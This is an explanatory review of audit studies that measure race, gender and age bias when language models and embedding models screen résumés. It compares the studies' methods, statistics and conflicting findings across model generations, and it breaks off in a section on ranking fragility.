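# Language models as résumé screeners: what audit studies reveal about their judgments

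## How language models screen résumés and how an audit study tests them

A résumé screener is a system that scores, ranks or selects job applications before a human reads them, or instead of a human. Employers and software vendors now build screeners on large language models, which are general-purpose programs that learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing and that follow instructions in ordinary language, known as the prompt. Such a model can judge applications for a job it wasn't specifically trained to screen for. Researchers use audit studies, also called correspondence experiments, to test whether its judgment depends on things that should not matter, such as the applicant's name. An audit study sends a decision-maker applications that are identical except for one signal and compares the decisions. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, and its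 measures and several of its weaknesses come from that earlier work.

### Three ways to screen with a model

In the simplest arrangement, the model reads one application at a time. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. For each applicant, the model received the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. The model wrote a short summary, scored the applicant from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism and "fit", and gave an overall recommendation on a scale from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". The employer still has to decide which score is high enough. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used a simpler version, in which the model sees a job posting and one candidate and answers yes or no to a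 phone interview.

A second arrangement places several candidates in one prompt and has the model pick one or rank them all. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind, including one in which the model played a hiring manager choosing between applicants and another in which it ranked résumés that did or did not list disability-related awards. This arrangement spares the employer from setting a pass mark, but an applicant's result depends on who else is in the prompt and possibly on the order in which the candidates are listed.

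The remaining method ranks by text similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The software computes one list, *j*, for the job description and one, *r*, for each résumé, and then sorts the résumés by how closely they match. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(*j*, *r*) = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| |*r*|)

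The result is a number for each résumé, with no reasons attached.

Developers trained older hiring software on applications that people had already rated. The program learned which features went with high ratings and used them to predict the ratings of new applicants. Language models, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, need no past ratings, only a general description of the task. This is convenient for an employer without good records, but it removes two ways to check the tool. With older software, one can hold back some rated applications to test how well the program reproduces the ratings, and one can search the ratings themselves for prejudice that the program would copy. A general-purpose model's judgments of applicants derive instead from its training text and from post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model follows instructions and what it avoids. Gaebler and colleagues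 warn that post-training may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

### The experiments on human employers

In earlier audits of hiring in the United States, researchers matched a White auditor with a Black or Hispanic one on traits such as height, age, dialect and dress, trained both for several days, and sent them to interview for the same job. Critics objected that training could not make two people identical, that the auditors knew the study's purpose, and that the expense kept the number of pairs so low that one bad match could determine the result. Written applications, which British researchers had been using since at least 1970, largely avoid these problems.

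Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to about 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, clerical work, administration and customer service. They used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find first names much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctive in the records but failed this check. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly gave an African-American name to one of each kind.

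Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which a decision-maker advances two groups. Here it was 3.2 points in favour of White names, which drew 50% more callbacks. The study estimates that a White name raised an applicant's chance of a callback as much as about eight extra years of work experience would.

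The larger and more recent benchmark is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). The researchers sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming for 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties. Each vacancy received up to four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Companies contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named applicants within 30 days. White-named applicants were therefore about 9% more likely to be contacted. That relative gap is far smaller than the one found in 2004, but the gaps in percentage points are closer, so a gap in points is hard to interpret without the base rate.

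Later papers disagree about the headline figure. Keita and colleagues quote 2.1 points; Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 and call it the gap within employers, after adjustment for employer and occupation. The original article supports 2.1. This is the average gap in favour of White names, from a regression that also accounts for the other traits on the applications, the region and the wave of the experiment. The figure 1.6 does occur in the main text, but for other quantities:

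- the race gap for one baseline type of applicant (male name, under 40, no listed club or pronouns, no associate degree);
- an estimate of how widely the race gap varies between companies;
- the penalty for White applicants who listed an LGBTQ club.

None of these is a within-employer average. A much smaller within-employer figure would also be surprising, since both applications in each pair went to the same vacancy, so the 2.1-point gap is already a difference between applicants to the same employer. Gao and colleagues find that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favours White names by 2.12 points. Because of the mix-up, they write that this exceeds the human gap, when it equals the correct figure of 2.1 points.

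Companies varied considerably around the average. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating and expected about one of those identifications to be wrong. A follow-up paper named 97 of the firms. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the typical employer in that paper called White applicants back around 9% more often than Black applicants, and the worst offenders roughly 24% more often. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Averaging over language models, or over jobs within one model, can hide similar differences.

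This benchmark also doesn't isolate human judgment. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through an outside hiring platform, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. The race gap varied little between platforms, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms. Still, the 2.1-point gap measures how companies responded to applications, including any effect of the software they used.

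### What the measures can show

Researchers can submit the same application to a language model twice, changing only the name. If the two versions receive different decisions, they form a discordant pair. Human recruiters would notice the duplicate résumé, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent different résumés to each advertisement and relied on random assignment to even out the differences over the whole sample.

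Discordant pairs contain all the information in the callback gap. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the White-named version gets a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named version does. Pairs with matching decisions cancel, which leaves

callback gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs of one kind and 443 of the other among 24,024, hence the 2.12 points in favour of White names. They then applied McNemar's test, which asks whether a split this lopsided could plausibly come from fair coin tosses:

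χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here χ² is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the same 1,396 discordant pairs had split evenly, the gap would be zero and the test would detect no difference, but nearly 6% of pairs would still have received different answers for the same qualifications. It is therefore better to report both the gap and the share of discordant pairs. Some discordant pairs may also be noise, because a model can return different outputs for identical requests. Auditors can measure this noise by submitting unchanged applications repeatedly and counting how often the decision changes.

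US regulators and courts are more familiar with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 80% is commonly treated as a warning sign. Calculating it requires only a record of who applied and who advanced. Without an experiment, however, the ratio cannot separate the screener's effect from the effect of differences among applicants.

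Comparing how many applicants advance from each group can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. A school receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, for a job that requires a teaching licence. Its screener advances everyone with a licence, which means 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B. Another school's screener advances licensed applicants from group A, but requires anyone with a group B name to have both a licence and five years' experience. That school has 50 licensed applicants in group A and 70 in group B, and 50 of those 70 have the experience, so 50 applicants advance from each group.

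| Screener's rule | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Adverse impact ratio | Group B's résumés advanced under group A names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 67% | 40 of 100 |
| Licence, plus five years for group B only | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100% | 70 of 100 |

The even-handed rule fails the 80% test, while the discriminatory rule gets a perfect score on it. Only the small audit study in the last column shows which rule discriminates.

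Gaebler and colleagues had a similar problem with real applicants. When they counted only the top mark of 5 as selection, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When they counted 4 and above, it selected White applicants more often, and when they counted 3 and above, the groups' selection rates were nearly equal. The estimates at the highest threshold were imprecise, but even exact ratios could not have shown whether the model was biased or the applicants differed in qualifications, so they then ran an audit.

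A callback gap of zero can mislead, because a screener that accepts everyone has one, and so does a screener that ignores the résumé's content and goes by its file size. An audit therefore needs a positive control, a test that the screener responds to a difference that should matter. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the stronger résumés served this purpose. They raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, a difference just short of the 5% significance level, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, which could easily be chance. Better credentials thus seemed to help Black applicants less. In the later experiment, an associate degree made no detectable difference to anybody's chances. Kline and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier work on jobs of this kind, so it need not count against the experiment, but it shows that a positive control has to be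 a qualification the employer cares about.

### Consistency without a right answer

Whether an applicant holds a teaching licence can be looked up, but "fit" and "potential" are matters of judgment. Two sensible head teachers could read the same file and disagree about whether eight years at one school shows loyalty or a lack of ambition, partly because they want different things from a teacher. Later performance would not settle the disagreement, since nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Gaebler and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell how far their model's ratings reflect qualifications. Their best evidence is an informal look, in which higher-rated candidates generally had more experience and more polished answers.

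An audit study tests whether the screener treats the same résumé the same way under two names. This measures consistency, so the auditor doesn't need to know whether either decision was correct. If the decisions differ, at least one is wrong by any standard that gives names no weight, though the audit can't show which. Matching decisions can both be wrong, since a model that marks down every applicant with an employment gap, whatever the reason for it, will pass. The premise that a name should carry no weight is itself a value judgment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act already establishes that premise for race and sex, so an auditor can rely on it without first settling what makes a good teacher.

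Names also suggest education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues note, so a gap between Emily and Lakisha might partly be a response to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks with the education of mothers who chose each name and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues likewise could not detect differences between individual first names within a race and sex. These results are reassuring about employers, but language models learn their associations from text, so the check has to be repeated for each model.

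Names can also suggest an applicant's age. Both experiments used names typical of people born in the late 1970s, and Gao and colleagues reused the lists for entry-level jobs in 2026, when people born in those years are approaching fifty. Since the Black and White lists cover the same birth years, this should not distort the comparison much. Other lists are not matched by birth year. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, chose the names that a statistical classifier rated most typical of each race and gender among North Carolina voters, without accounting for birth year or class.

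Swapping names also misses every other way group membership can affect a decision. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a screener that deletes names and pronouns before judging applicants. An audit that swaps names would correctly find no gap, but the screener could still penalise applicants for proxy cues, details such as a college, a club or a turn of phrase from which group membership can be inferred. When the researchers removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from the teaching applications, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left, and the model's adverse impact ratios changed relatively little.

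## Audits that score one candidate at a time

Most name-swap audits give the model one application per call and ask for a score or a yes-or-no answer. No rival candidate appears in the prompt, so a consistent difference between two versions of an application must come from the name. Researchers have tested dozens of models this way, but they disagree about which groups the models favour, sometimes about the same model.

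### Two scoring studies

Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each of their 801 teaching applications, one for every combination of four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. They replaced the name throughout the résumé and interview transcript, changed pronouns and titles to match, and removed remarks that would contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. Since a college can also reveal race or gender, they replaced it with one of three large Texas universities, picked at random. To check that the models picked up the intended signals, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group.

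Across the eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, women scored moderately higher than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller in Mistral's two models. One possible reason was that the school district is racially diverse, which might make minority teachers seem a better fit. The researchers substituted a mostly White district in West Virginia, and the pattern remained. It also remained when they reworded the prompt in four ways, removed the interview transcripts, or added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. They ran all these checks only on GPT-3.5.

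An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 generated résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale of 0 to 100. They drew each résumé's experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and gave it a name typical of a Black or White man or woman. Compared with White men who had similar résumés, White women scored 0.22 points higher, Black women 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower.

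Black men scored 0.30 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.16 points above White women, so the overall race difference is only 0.07 points in favour of White candidates. An audit that reports one race gap for men and women combined could miss a penalty that falls only on Black men.

An average loss of a third of a point out of 100 can affect which Black men pass. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the loss can't have been the same for every Black man. The average would be about the same if six in a hundred lost five points and the others lost nothing, and five points matter to anyone near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of the résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than comparable White men, while White women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

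An and colleagues later extended the study to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B in *PNAS Nexus*. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below White men. Because each résumé carried only one name, the design measures average gaps but can't show how often a new name would change a particular applicant's result.

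### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies and invented four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender, and differ only in name. The model receives the company, job title, location and date of the posting, then one candidate's profile, and must answer with one word. It gets no description of the duties or requirements.

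GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names comes from 1,396 discordant pairs, of which 953 favoured the White name and 443 the Black one. If both names had been equally likely to be favoured, about 698 pairs would have favoured the White name, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual count is more than thirteen standard deviations higher. McNemar's test, which makes this comparison, treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

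GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates. The adverse impact ratio is about 98%, far above the 80% level below which it would be a warning sign. The relative gap is larger for rejections. The model rejected roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of White-named ones, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

The table gives the results for all fourteen models. "None" means the confidence interval includes zero. The yes rates come from the race audit, and the share of discordant pairs is calculated from the published counts.

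| Model | Yes rate | Race gap in points, and group favoured | Discordant pairs (race) | Gender gap in points, and group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 2.12, White | 5.8% | 1.92, men |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | None (0.14, Black) | 7.4% | None (0.11, men) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | None (0.16, Black) | 3.7% | 0.53, women |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | None (0.16, Black) | 11.7% | 0.68, women |
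| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | None (0.35, Black) | 9.5% | 5.80, women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | 0.37, Black | 8.1% | None (0.03, women) |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | 0.40, Black | 6.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.61, Black | 3.8% | 1.85, women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 0.67, Black | 2.3% | 0.18, women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 0.70, Black | 4.1% | 0.41, women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 1.04, Black | 9.2% | 2.12, women |
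| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 1.04, Black | 5.6% | 0.63, women |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 1.60, Black | 5.9% | 0.67, women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 3.01, Black | 15.2% | 0.84, women |

None of the thirteen later models significantly favours White names. Nine favour Black names, although the gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The largest gap, for Llama-3.1-8B, is bigger than GPT-3.5-turbo's.

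GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in more than one pair in nine, but these pairs were split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the White name and 1,421 the Black one. It is unclear how many of these differences were due to the names. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero and treated each answer as fixed. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that a temperature of zero doesn't make a model fully deterministic. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs with unchanged profiles.

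GPT-oss-120b gave a yes to 13% of candidates in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, though both audits used the same prompt and built profiles the same way. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. It doesn't invalidate the race and gender gaps, because each gap compares candidates within a single run, but it is more than ten times the size of any race gap in the table.

### Did the bias reverse?

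Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of hiring bias reversed between model generations. None of the thirteen recent models in their study, which come from eight companies, significantly favours White names on this task. But their evidence about older models comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, and other researchers who tested GPT-3.5 got different results.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave 120 real anonymous résumés under different names to seven older models, including GPT-3.5. In separate queries, they asked whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay.

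| Audit | What GPT-3.5 judged | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications, scored 1 to 5 | Minority applicants scored higher | Women scored higher |
| An and colleagues | Invented entry-level résumés, scored 0 to 100 | Black men scored below White men, Black women above White women | Women scored higher |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Real résumés from many fields, hire or not | Not tested | Women more likely to be hired (average of seven models) |
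| Gao and colleagues | Short invented profiles, yes or no | White names favoured | Men favoured |

Gao and colleagues' finding on gender is the exception among these audits. If GPT-3.5 already favoured women in the other audits, later models had no male advantage to reverse in them. The evidence on race is more mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran list *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), another audit in which a GPT model scored résumés, among the studies that found penalties for minority applicants.

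Part of the disagreement may come from different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues used version 0125, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. But audits of the same version can also disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé-screening audits of version 0613. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

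The task is the more likely explanation. In the teaching audit, the model read a full résumé and a long interview transcript, then wrote a summary before scoring the candidate. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, it read a few lines of data and had to answer immediately. A name may affect the score more when the model has so little other information. Running GPT-3.5 on both sets of materials with both prompts would test this fairly easily, but nobody has done it.

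Results for newer models also conflict. Most of the five models in the *PNAS Nexus* study scored Black men below White men. All but GPT-3.5 date from 2024, so at least two of the 2024 models showed this gap. Gao and colleagues report a single race gap for men and women combined, so an advantage for Black women could offset a penalty for Black men. They created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, so they could check this with their existing data. In *FAIRE* (2025), another résumé-scoring test, Llama 3.3 70B gave lower scores to résumés altered to suggest a Black applicant in all ten sets of results, by 0.06 to 0.77 points. Gao and colleagues detected no race gap in that model.

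Audits that ask about pay still find a bias toward men. Gerszberg and colleagues found that most of their models, including GPT-3.5, offered women less than men with the same résumé, even though the models were more likely to hire women. Keita and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and four other models estimated higher salaries for the male version of a résumé. One of those four, GPT-4o-mini, favours women in the yes-or-no audit.

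Gao and colleagues also suggest that models have moved back towards neutrality as training methods matured. They base this on three OpenAI models, whose race gap goes from 2.12 points in favour of White names (2023) to 0.61 points in favour of Black names (2024) to no detectable gap (2026). The other companies' models don't fit this pattern. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, is the newest model in the panel and has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Meta's two models, released four months apart in 2024, have gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. These two models differ greatly in size, so size may matter as much as date.

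Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models on 12 hiring profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. For yes-or-no decisions, they found a gap of 0.2 points in favour of White names, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On a 1-to-5 scale, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These results are compatible with the smaller gaps that Gao and colleagues found.

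Both teams switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many current models produce before answering, wherever they could. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the advantage those models gave Black names shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. This check was exploratory and had wide margins of error. But employers may well leave reasoning on, and most of the published figures come from models with it off.

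In yes-or-no tests that swap names, the gaps in recent models are mostly below two points and more often favour women and Black applicants than men and White applicants. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) gave models a job description and a résumé to match, and Keita and colleagues cite it for the finding that recent models are less biased by explicit race and gender. The claim that newer models have smaller gaps is weaker than the claim of a reversal, but it holds up better and doesn't depend on how GPT-3.5 behaved on one task.

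### The post-training explanation

The usual explanation for gaps in favour of women and minority applicants is post-training. A model first learns from text that includes whatever people have written about who is competent and employable. If post-training then trains the model to avoid slighting women or minorities, it may overcompensate and score them higher than a White man with the same résumé.

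Several teams have proposed versions of this explanation, but most have not tested it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) call the cause unclear and offer post-training as a hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the teaching study. An and colleagues suggest that debiasing may have overcompensated in some respects, but also that the training text may overrepresent certain social views. Their results fit poorly with a general correction, which should have helped Black men too. The salary results also fit poorly, since a model that had learned to favour women in general should not offer them less money.

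Gao and colleagues' figures give little support to their observation that models favouring Black names also tend to favour women, a pattern one would expect if a single training practice caused both. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the race gap and the gender gap is about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.07, so the pattern, like the reversal, depends on that one model.

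A direct test of the explanation has to compare the same model before and after post-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, did this for ten openly available models, all released in 2025 or later. Their main experiment asks the model to choose between two candidates, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above, but the before-and-after comparison is still relevant. A base model, which has had no post-training, may continue a prompt with almost anything, so the researchers restricted every answer to one of the two candidates' names.

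Post-training moved choices towards Black applicants by 1.5 points on average and towards women by 1.1 points, both in the direction the explanation predicts. However, two models account for nearly all of the shift on race. Google's Gemma 3 went from 7.1 points against Black applicants to 0.2 points against them, and IBM's Granite 4 went from 6.5 points against them to 1.0 in their favour. Without these two, the average shift is close to zero. The gender shift also depends heavily on one model, but without that model it is still about half a point and statistically significant.

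The base models also cast doubt on the explanation's first premise, that models absorb a preference for White names from ordinary text. Only three of the ten base models significantly favoured White applicants, while five significantly favoured Black ones. The two with a strong preference for White names, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, also made choices that hardly depended on how well a candidate's skills matched the job. Models may react to names when they make little use of qualifications, but this is at best a partial explanation, because the base version of Moonlight was just as insensitive to skills and showed no preference by race.

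The clearest effect of post-training was to move choices against applicants over 45, by an average of 3.6 points. Eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. Results from intermediate versions of the model Olmo 3 suggest that the shift occurs when the model learns to imitate example answers. The same stage produced the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications.

These experiments show that post-training can change which groups a model favours. But for race, they don't show the consistent shift across models that the explanation depends on. They also include no model from 2023 or 2024, so they can't settle what happened between those years. The effect on age is also hard to call an overcorrection, because correcting for age bias would presumably have helped older applicants.

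### Can the screener tell who is qualified?

Post-training made the models in that experiment better at using qualifications, but none of the single-application audits described so far strictly tested whether the model could use them. Webster (2025) made this the main question of *Fairness Is Not Enough*. He tested the free versions of eight consumer platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. Five offered both a fast and a slower model, which made 13 variants in all. He invented three résumés, one each for the jobs of finance director, human resources manager and senior vice president for fraud. Three experienced recruiters judged them a strong, a moderate and a weak fit, with average scores of 76, 55 and 33.

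In a name-swap test, the effect of names varied by platform and job, with no consistent direction. The fast version of Gemini scored the weak fraud résumé 8 to 24 points lower with any name than with the name blacked out. Some other variants showed almost no effect. The fast version of Grok gave every group exactly the same average score as the nameless version for both the finance and human resources jobs.

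Webster then submitted each résumé for the two jobs it didn't fit. For the human resources job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the matching résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster measures each variant's performance by the share of the variation in scores that depends on whether résumé and job match. This share ranged from 0.79 for the fast version of ChatGPT to 0.00 for Grok. He calls the combination of balanced scores and poor judgment an "Illusion of Neutrality".

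A further test shows that Grok was responding to financial terms. Webster wrote two résumés for the finance job, both for applicants with careers in the service industry and no relevant experience. One was plain and well written. The other was full of financial terms used in irrelevant ways, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the plain résumé 15 and the other 92. The slower version of Mistral's LeChat made nearly the same mistake, scoring them 10 and 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

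All 13 variants, including Grok, gave significantly different scores to the strong, moderate and weak résumés when each was submitted for the job it matched, so Grok did not simply approve everyone. Only the mismatched applications showed that the job had little effect on some variants' scores, so an easier positive control would have missed the problem.

Webster's study is small, covering three office jobs with one résumé each, and the mid-2025 consumer chatbots he tested may behave differently from the software that employers buy. He discloses that he was a contractor for Microsoft, which owns Copilot, when he wrote the paper, though not when he collected the data. Even so, his mismatch test would be easy to add to a larger audit. Gao and colleagues could have submitted their accounting candidates for nursing jobs and counted how often GPT-3.5-turbo still answered yes. Its overall yes rate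 was 91% and the prompt contained no job description, so it may have answered yes most of the time.

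## Audits of ranking by text similarity

An embedding model ranks résumés against each other, and the employer reads from the top. The best-known audit of this method found a strong preference for White names, which most recent scoring audits did not find. The audit's result depends heavily on which names the researchers chose.

### From text to shortlist

The screening software represents each résumé and the job description as a list of numbers, called a vector. It ranks the résumés by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the job description's, then advances those at the top, such as the highest 10%.

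An invented example with three numbers per text shows how a name can affect a résumé's ranking. The numbers represent accounting content, management content and everything else, in that order. The job description has the vector (3, 4, 0), and the employer will interview one person. A résumé with the vector (4, 3, 0) has a similarity to the job description of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, since both vectors have length 5.

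| Résumé | Vector | Similarity to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A, no name | (4, 3, 0) | 0.960 |
| Candidate A, one name | (4, 3, 0.5) | 0.955 |
| Candidate A, another name | (4, 3, 1) | 0.941 |
| Candidate B | (3, 2, 0) | 0.943 |

Candidate A gets the interview with no name or with the first name, but loses it to B with the second name, even though A's accounting and management numbers stay the same. The second name adds something that the job description lacks, which turns the résumé's vector away from the job description's. This can happen even if the name doesn't suggest a bad accountant. In a real model, the individual numbers don't have such clear meanings, and a name can also turn a résumé's vector towards the job description's.

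Changing the names in a text can change its embedding. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) swapped the names of people and countries in short film plots and compared the versions using 14 embedding models. The average similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, whereas it would be 1 if names made no difference. The effect should be smaller in résumés, which normally have one name at the top of a long page, but the differences between competing résumés are also small.

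### The 2024 audit

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models built on the openly available language model Mistral-7B: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. In April 2024, these were the best at finding relevant documents among open embedding models of their size or larger. The researchers collected 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, from chief executives to secondary school teachers. They put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.

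The researchers used 120 first names. The main tests used 80, with 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The other 40 were White names for a separate test of name frequency. For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest similarity, averaged over ten wordings of the task. They then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups were selected at equal rates. With three models and nine occupations, there were 27 tests for each comparison.

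A positive control compared résumés without names. Those from the same occupation as the job description scored an average of 0.0437 higher than those from other occupations. The models could therefore recognise relevant résumés, but the margin is narrow enough that a name that shifts a score by a few thousandths could matter.

The table shows the share of tests in which one group passed at a significantly higher rate.

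| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
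| White and Black names, equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| White and Black names, résumé cut to name and job title | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

Black men's names did worst. White men's names were favored over them in all 27 tests, and Black women's names in 18. Women's names were favored more often than men's among Black applicants and slightly more often among White applicants, yet men's names were favored more often when the researchers combined the races. This is arithmetically possible because each comparison has its own pool and cut-off, but Wilson and Caliskan don't explain it, so relying on the overall gender figure would be a mistake.

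These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, reports that Black men's names, compared with White men's, "were selected 0% of the time". The experiment found that White men's names passed at a significantly higher rate in every test, but many Black men's names could also have passed.

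A gap can also be statistically significant but very small. The 20 teaching résumés, each under 80 names, make 1,600 entries, which the models rank again for each of 52 job descriptions. The chi-square test treats the selected entries as independent, although they come from the same few résumés and names. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) shows how such repetition can mislead. A first analysis of biographies treated hundreds of millions of pairs, formed from a few thousand biographies, as separate observations, and gave a p-value near zero for a difference in similarity of 0.0046.

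*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews fairness studies of hiring tools and finds that 75% of the results were reported without any estimate of variability. The paper also re-evaluates the 2024 data.

### Common names and short résumés

In the main tests, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of online text. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio to match the relative sizes of the White and Black populations in the United States. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with the models favouring Black names in 14 of 27 tests and White names in six. The Brookings summary omits this reversal.

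The main result still matters to applicants despite the reversal. If a model prefers common names and White applicants more often have them, Black applicants still lose places. But the reversal undermines the inference that the models prefer White applicants because of what they associate with race. The 2026 paper *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* likewise accepts that the ranking is sensitive to identity, but says the audit can't determine whether social associations, name frequency or something else causes it.

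Frequency can't be the whole explanation either. On the published lists, the typical Black man's name is more than three times as common as the typical Black woman's name, yet the models favoured the women's names in most tests. The frequency counts are also crude because they include every use of a word, so the counts for "May" and "Hope" include their ordinary uses, and the count for "Virginia" includes the state. Matching names on frequency also changed other signals, such as the applicant's apparent age. The equally common White names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest an older applicant than Sarah or Luke does.

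Shortening the résumés to a name and a job title gave the name more weight. The gaps between groups widened, but their direction became less consistent. The models favored Black names in a third of the tests, up from 8.6% with full résumés, and women's names in a third, up from 11.1%. If the models had a uniform preference for White men, giving the name more weight should have strengthened it.

### Name effects and general fragility

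Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, asked how often a small edit removes a résumé from the shortlist. They tested two embedding models from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral, using 525 generated résumés, 1,175 résumés from a public collection and 154 job postings. Their measure, exclusion, is the share of the top *n* résumés that fall out of the top *n* after an edit:

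exclusion = (résumés that drop out of the top *n*) / *n*

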